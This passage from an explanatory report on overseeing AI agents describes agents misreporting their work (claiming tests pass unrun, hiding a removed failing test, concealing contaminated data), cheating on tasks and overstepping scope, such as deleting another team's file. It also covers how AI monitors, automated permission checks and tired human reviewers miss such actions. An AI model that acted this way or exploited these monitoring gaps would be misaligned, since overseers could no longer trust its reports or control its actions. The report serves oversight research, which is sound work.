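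Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be above zero. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but not for this limit. The positive scores among agents that departed most from their plans are better evidence of drift, because nothing in the measure forces them to be positive. But a report that resembles the plan may still describe the outcome correctly.

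### False claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the log failed to support an agent's claims, but their method failed a check against hand coding. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple rules couldn't settle. When the researchers coded 99 of these claims by hand, they agreed with the model only 56% of the time. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding.

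The study measures what agents leave out of their reports, and the researchers drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The hand-coded sample can't supply that rate either, because the researchers selected it to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

In some clear cases from the sample, agents reported results without taking the steps that would have produced them. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command to do so.

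Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language model to look for agents that oversold their success (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own work. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, so these figures exclude milder exaggeration.

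### Choices the user never hears about

A good summary should leave out most actions, because a report that covered every one would be as long as the log. A clerk reading the summary needs to know if the agent paid an invoice without finding a delivery note, but not that it opened the same purchase order three times. Counting omitted actions doesn't capture this difference because it gives every action equal weight.

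Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, focus on the choices that a user would want to check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors, which are AI models that review an agent's work. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- The researchers deleted requirements from a program's specification, and the monitor had to find the behaviour that the specification no longer covered.
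- They changed five behaviours in each program so that it contradicted its specification but still passed its existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept similar answers when the specification requires exact matches.
- They took real SWE-chat sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the choice that the user needed to confirm.

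When the eight models tested read the original records of the real sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence between 34% and 55% of the time, even though they had been told that every session contained a choice worth raising. Long records made the task harder. Averaged over three of the models, the rate fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

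A monitor must also recognise when there is nothing to report. Sun and colleagues tested this with 50 sessions that contained a choice the user should hear about and 50 that didn't. They also tried a method that groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and links each item to its place in the original record. The table shows how often three monitors raised an alert.

| Monitor and record | Alerts when there was a choice to disclose | Alerts when there was nothing to disclose |
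|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, organised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, original | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, organised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, original | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3, organised | 54% | 16% |

With the original record, none of the three monitors was much better than chance. Luna caught most of the important choices only because it raised an alert almost every time. Organising the record helped GLM-5.3 most, but its alerts would still be hard to use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs contain a choice the user should hear about. At GLM-5.3's rates, it would catch 54 of them and raise 144 false alarms, so only about one alert in four would be right. Even that figure may be too high, because a monitor got credit for an alert whether or not it had identified the right choice.

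The benchmark doesn't show how often agents leave important choices out of their reports, because the researchers selected or created the examples. They also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks, and one run shows how a report can mislead without containing a false number. The agent reported that extra training data had raised a model's accuracy by 3.33 percentage points, but didn't disclose that eight of the 80 extra examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy. When the researchers added a review procedure that made the agent examine such evidence, it found the overlap, told the user and kept the original version. They ran each task just once with the procedure and once without it, so the results can't show how reliably it works.

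### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts could reveal choices that the final report leaves out. This reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint that changes a model's answer and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. Suppose the invoice agent learns from a note that the manager expects approval. If the agent then approves invoices it would otherwise have held, but writes only about matching amounts, its reasoning is unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 papers that found models' stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced their answers.

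More recently, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating meant going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the models' reasoning and actions may have missed some cases.

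*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating, so asking them was not a reliable check. Analysing their written reasoning didn't catch every case either, though some of it was revealing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then taking them anyway.

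Zhang describes an agent that was updating a set of tests and removed one that kept failing. It noted the removal in its reasoning, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick. A developer who read the reasoning could have caught the removal, but one who read only the report would have had no reason to look for it.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A mention of a deleted test gives a reviewer something to investigate, but the lack of any such mention doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. These cases are also better evidence of whether reviewers can detect forbidden actions than of whether the reasoning is faithful, since a model can describe a forbidden action openly and still give the wrong reason for taking it.

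Users may not see the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of SWE-chat sessions contained any separately recorded reasoning, and the entries had a median length of 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think these were probably summaries.

### Why reported success needs checking

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

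Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If its record counted only whether it had freed the space, this run would look like a success.

The rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test for cheating, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat on a company's invoices. But the gap between the best and worst models is too wide for a company to assume that all agents are equally honest about whether they finished a job.

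Relying on self-reports can also make a worse agent look better. Suppose Agent A handles 920 of 1,000 invoices correctly and reports all 80 failures. Agent B handles 900 correctly but reports 50 of its 100 failures as successes. Their self-reported success rates are 92% and 95%. A company that used these figures to decide how much autonomy to grant would give more to Agent B, even though it makes more mistakes.

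### Evidence the agent doesn't write

A company can keep the log where the agent can't change it, and reviewers don't need to read every line. In SWE-chat, only 1,148 actions, or 0.3% of the total, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder. Software could list every such action beside the agent's report, whether or not the agent mentioned it. But a logged command to send a payment doesn't prove that the money arrived, so the clerk would also need the bank's record.

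Test results are independent only if the agent can't tamper with the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. It used hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files to try to detect the cheating. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. The AI judge in the SWE-chat study did much worse, perhaps because matching a vague claim to a long log is harder than spotting an obvious cheat.

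Other researchers are wary of relying on AI judges alone. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating its automated review found, but warns that the review may have missed others. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This works in a test environment, but a company can't plant every shortcut an agent might find in its real accounts.

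Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about actions and claims about results differently. "I posted the payment" can link to the tool call that posted it. "All tests pass" should link to the step that verified it. If the log contains no such step, software can mark the claim as unverified. For the invoice agent, "the goods arrived" would link to the delivery note, and the clerk would see immediately if the agent had never opened one. She would still need to read the note, because the agent might have opened one for a different order.

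## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve its work?

An invoice agent can ask a clerk to approve its plan for a batch of invoices, a single action such as sending a payment, or its finished work. If she reviews the plan, she judges only the general approach. Reviewing a single action lets her stop harm before it happens, but she has to decide from a line or two of text, and nearly every request is harmless. When she reviews finished work, she has all the evidence, but she has to work out where to look, and some of the money may already have gone.

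Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people give each request less attention as they get more of them. But the approval rate alone doesn't show this, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people are good at finding faults in them either, because a user may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach. In the planning experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as flawless ones.

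Users' own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar prompts, growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval can thus come from habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. Many people also avoid some or all prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval.

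Approval prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports don't show how common such accidents are, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

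Approving without checking can be sensible when errors are rare and cheap. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, an error costs $40, and checking a payment takes the clerk a minute, or 50 cents of her time. Even if she caught every error, checking would save an average of 4 cents per payment. If the agent asks to change a supplier's bank details and a mistake would cost $30,000, checking would save an average of $30 at the same error rate. But if both requests appear in the same box with the same button, she may get used to approving payments without checking and do the same with changes to bank details.

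### A planted dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

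Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to the automated check in its "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

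The testers would have added little protection beyond the check, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past it.

About 17% of testers refused the planted command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason so many testers approved the command, because about five in six did so even early on. The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

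Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose live database is at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the experiment shows how many dangerous commands they caught but not how well they told dangerous ones from safe ones.

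Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It therefore didn't catch dangerous commands by blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. An agent's real mistakes can be harder to recognise than a command chosen for being clearly dangerous, because they tend to look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal.

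Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

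Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all 24 harmful sessions in each mode, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual mode, even though the modes are equally safe. To rule this out, a reader would need to know how many sessions each mode had and how many the systems flagged.

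An independent experiment found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

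Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them for unwanted actions. Those actions were also less clearly wrong. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as a failure to block, but many travellers might welcome the call.

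### Reviewers who approve more over time

Programmers usually review finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone has to approve before it joins the main code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects in 2025. Together, these reviewers gave 11,429 reviews.

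Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of their reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

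Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences, explains the pattern better than a justified rise in trust. Reviewers may instead have learned that the agents were good, or the agents may have improved, and the evidence against these explanations is weaker than it first looks.

Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The typical agent pull request stayed about the same size, so reviewers probably weren't getting smaller changes to check. But better agents would also produce this pattern, since their changes could be the same length and contain fewer faults.

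A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents improved, because a new version reaches experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time. It is still consistent with reviewers having learned through experience that the agents were good. The effects of experience and date are also hard to separate for any one person, because later reviews always come at later dates, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

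The main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues reason that people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the work as closely as before. But a comment usually records something the reviewer wants to raise, not how closely she read. Reviewers would approve better code more often and comment on it less, even if they read it just as closely. A reviewer with good evidence that an agent is reliable also has reason to inspect its work less.

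The time between submission and review is also inconclusive. It rose from a median of 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but the work may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The study therefore shows that reviewers came to rely on agents more, but not whether they were wrong to do so. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many faults got past reviewers early on with how many did later.

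### Confident reviews of faulty work

Dissanayake and colleagues knew where the faults were because they had planted them. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the error. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

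Participants rarely failed because they hadn't checked at all. The table follows the 71 cases through the stages of a successful review.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Code contained a silent error | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant tested something specific to the task | 40 |
| The result exposed the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
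| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted test. The largest drop-off was from checking something to checking something relevant. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Similarly, the clerk could recheck an invoice's arithmetic without learning that the goods never arrived.

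Detection improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the error and more people understood what they saw. Practice may have helped as well as feedback, and the two effects can't be separated because everyone received feedback.

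A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the error came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed the visible checks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). If this pattern holds, a single success could be enough to end the added alertness.

The second figure is based on only 11 errors from six people. Even if we treat the errors as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 41%. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing from 8% to 75% of the errors depending on the task, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But participants did about equally well overall whether the silent error came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%), so the experiment is only weak evidence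 that a visible failure makes people more attentive and that the effect fades.

### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events since Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. According to *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partly automated driving, the main finding is that people become less likely to notice an infrequent signal over time, with most of the decline in the first 15 minutes. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little.

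People watching an automated system for a single fault can become less likely to notice it over time if they also have other tasks. In the flight simulation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), some participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system handled the engines. More of them noticed its one failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it occurred in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the engines did equally well in both periods. A clerk who approves payments in between other work is more like the participants who had several tasks.

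Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge thought it "humanly impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for unlikely faults for much more than half an hour. One common remedy was to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval button has the same weakness, because people can click it without checking the work.

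Bainbridge's other objection was that an operator may not know what correct behaviour looks like. If a computer's decisions are too fast or complicated for a person to follow, the person can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. This explains the missed silent errors better than tiredness does, because participants spent several minutes on each program and actively tested it, but often didn't know what to test. Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose the skills they needed when the machine failed, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which silent errors do not.

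The older research on radar operators doesn't apply exactly to people approving an agent's work. The operators watched a screen on which almost nothing happened, whereas an agent that needs permission interrupts its user and waits. Users who approve a dangerous command in the first few minutes haven't been working long enough for their vigilance to decline. They may have misread the command or assumed that a capable agent's request was probably fine.

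### Asking less often

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people only the questions that matter. There is good evidence that this reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for 720 of them. When a second AI agent reviewed those requests instead, 713 went ahead and seven did not. The coding agent found another way to proceed in four of the seven cases, and the other three reached a person.

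These figures don't show whether people judge three requests better than they would have judged 720. Yan's experiment comes closer to testing this. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, who should have refused seven of them because they went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% among people who were asked about all 18 actions. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten may have done little to reduce fatigue.

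A third group wrote its own standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of unwanted actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action separately.

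Approval prompts could also give more information. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that they show whether the user can undo an action. For the clerk, a request to send money abroad would then look different from a request to save a draft, and would state the amount, the recipient and the effect. This would address the uninformative prompts in the file-damage reports, but it remains a proposal. Yan's results support it only indirectly, at best, because all the participants saw plain descriptions.

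### Planted errors and samples

Planted errors are a proven way to measure whether people are paying attention, since they produced the clearest results above. A company could occasionally add an invoice with no delivery note to the clerk's queue and make sure the software would never pay it. Such tests might also keep people alert, but this is less certain. The improvement between rounds and the brief effect of a visible failure both suggest it, though neither result isolates the effect of a planted error.

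Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to hold an operator's attention, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Telling the clerk afterwards which errors were planted as tests might prevent this loss of trust. It would also give her feedback on missed errors that she would otherwise get months later, if at all.

Another option is to check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. If a clerk spends one minute on each invoice and catches 14% of the errors, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, she finds seven. If she spends the same total time redoing 100 randomly chosen invoices, at ten minutes each, she finds about five, assuming she catches every error in the sample.

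She stops slightly fewer errors with the sample, but learns far more about the agent. If she finds five errors in 100 invoices, she will estimate an error rate of about 5%, which is right. If she finds seven in 1,000, she will estimate 0.7%, because she doesn't know about the 43 she missed. Sampling doesn't stop errors among the other 900 invoices, so it suits work that the company can correct later. None of the experiments above tests sampling, and the case for it rests on this arithmetic. Yu and colleagues propose related measures, such as a second inspection when someone approves a long run of pull requests and limits on how many one person reviews, but didn't test them either.

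### Automated checks

The most direct evidence is for automated checks, though much of it comes from companies that sell them. Besides Anthropic's 89%, Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. They caution that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but noted that Anthropic's check missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

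Independent tests show that permission checks work better when the user's request states the limits of the job. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three coding agents, including Claude Code. When requests left the limits unstated, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond them. When the researchers wrote the limits into the requests, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of such actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

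Written limits also helped the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran 128 tasks on each of the three agents with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an action outside them. This may be the easiest of the remedies, since a person only has to write a sentence once rather than stay alert all day.

These checks judge whether an action is allowed or dangerous, not whether the work is correct. An invoice agent is allowed to pay an approved supplier even if the goods never arrived, so the clerk would need a separate check that compares each payment with a delivery note. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, it said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully.

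Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. A clerk who sees only the payments that a check has held back learns nothing about the ones it wrongly let through, so some of the invoices she redoes should be ones the check passed.

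## How long a record justifies less checking?

Suppose the clerk redoes 300 of the agent's invoices and finds every one correct. The agent's true error rate, the share it would get wrong over a very long run of similar work, could still be above zero. An agent that gets one invoice in 500 wrong has a better than even chance of getting 300 in a row right.

### The rule of three

If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, so that one wrong invoice makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of *n* correct invoices in a row is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is therefore evidence against high values of *p*. The usual upper bound is the value at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

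(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 invoices the exact bound is 0.99%, so the clerk can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that this agent's rate is below 1% also depends on what the clerk knew about the agent beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

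Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. Ruling out a harmful-output rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. A model can easily pass a short test by luck. One with a rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output in 520 trials.

Before she starts, the clerk also has to decide how many invoices to check. If she restarts the count after every error and stops when she reaches 300 correct invoices in a row, even an agent with a 1% error rate will eventually pass, after about 1,940 invoices on average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends setting minimum acceptable results before running any tests.

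### After a failure

If one of the *n* invoices is wrong, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no more than one error is 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

One error in 300 therefore raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. The table shows how many invoices the clerk would need to check to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 invoices | Invoices needed for "below 1%" |
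|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The required record gets much longer when the observed error rate is close to the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out for systems that learn by trial and error. An agent with a true error rate of 0.9% might need tens of thousands of invoices to show that its rate is below 1%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, therefore allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the confidence interval for its success rate still extends down to 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

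### Will the next batch be clean?

The clerk may care less about the long-run rate than about whether the next batch will contain an error. The Beta-Binomial model, the Bayesian method that updated her estimate after each invoice, can answer this too. If her starting belief, or prior, is uniform, she treats every success rate *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* correct invoices, the chance that the next *m* are all correct is

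∫q^(n+m) dq / ∫q^n dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For *n* = *m* = 300, this is 301/601, or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same result for running time: with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

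The formula can also help decide how far to extend an agent's freedom at each step. If the clerk wants a 90% chance that the next unchecked batch contains no errors, the batch can be about a ninth as long as her clean record, or 33 invoices after 300. She must then check at least some of that batch later, because unchecked invoices add nothing to the record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar but more cautious method by Bishop and colleagues, which limits the use of a driverless car at first and extends it as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

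A different prior can change the answer a lot. The table shows each prior as an equivalent number of correct and wrong invoices.

| Prior belief | Chance of 300 correct, before any record | Chance of 300 more correct, after 300 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1 correct, 1 wrong) | 0.3% | 50% |
| Doubtful (98 correct, 2 wrong) | 6% | 33% |
| Confident (999 correct, 1 wrong) | 77% | 81% |

The record changes the uniform prior quickly because that prior is so weak. Someone with the confident prior ends up the most certain, but the record changes her confidence by only four points. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more extreme case. A company wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The company can reach that conclusion only if it essentially held it before the test.

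### When the check misses errors

The clerk can count only the errors she finds. If her check catches a share *d* of them, errors show up at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of silent errors. If the clerk does equally well, 300 apparently clean invoices support an error rate below about 2.5%, not 1%. She would need about 770 to support 1%. If she catches only 14% of errors, 300 such invoices support only a rate below about 7%.

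She could roughly estimate *d* by planting errors. Finding 28 of 71, as those participants did, is consistent with a true detection rate from about 29% to 51%. At 29%, the bound after 300 invoices is 3.4%. Detection also varies by type of error. If the clerk's procedure is out of date, as in the $45,000 case, no number of clean invoices puts an upper bound on how often the resulting error occurs.

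### What an error costs

How long a record the clerk needs also depends on what an error costs. By the earlier rule, a check is worth its cost *c* only if *c* is less than *p* × *d* × *L*, where *L* is the loss from an error. A clean record limits *p* × *d* to about 3/n, so the clerk can reasonably stop once

n > 3L/c

If a check costs 50 cents and an error costs $40, a reviewer needs a record of 240 clean invoices to justify checking less. For changes to a supplier's bank details, where an error costs $30,000, the reviewer would need 180,000 clean changes, more than most companies would see in decades. In practice, a person should keep checking those changes.

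The detection rate drops out of the formula because a poor check makes the record less convincing but also makes continuing that check less useful, by the same factor. A long clean record can therefore justify dropping a poor check without showing that the agent is reliable, and a better check might still find many errors.

The formula also uses a single value for the loss, so the clerk needs a separate record for each kind of action. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

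### Errors that come together

The rule of three assumes independent errors, but an agent that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it every time. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If tasks come in groups of *m* and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of independent tasks is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 300 invoices came from 12 suppliers, with 25 from each, and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 88 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation, but grouping does make a clean record weaker evidence. The clerk could learn more from the same amount of checking by taking fewer invoices from each of more suppliers.

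### Getting it right every time

An agent may also get a task right once and fail it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

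The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average chance of being right on all 16 tries was 85.8%. The table compares three models' results with the results expected if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single answer right | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
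| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because they tended to fail on the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of being right on one try and a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four, so trying again hardly helped. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Running the invoice agent twice and comparing the answers could expose the occasional errors but not the ones it makes every time.

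These rates don't predict errors at work, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes only about 82% (0.99^20) of 20-step jobs without an error. A clean record of 300 single steps therefore supports much less than 99% success on 20-step jobs. Supporting 99% would take about 6,000 clean steps, the same amount of work as 300 clean 20-step jobs. Testing whole jobs is better because it also shows whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes and whether the steps interfere with one another.

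Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but five runs are too few to show how reliable a model is on any single task. Even if all five succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%.

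### New tasks, inputs and versions

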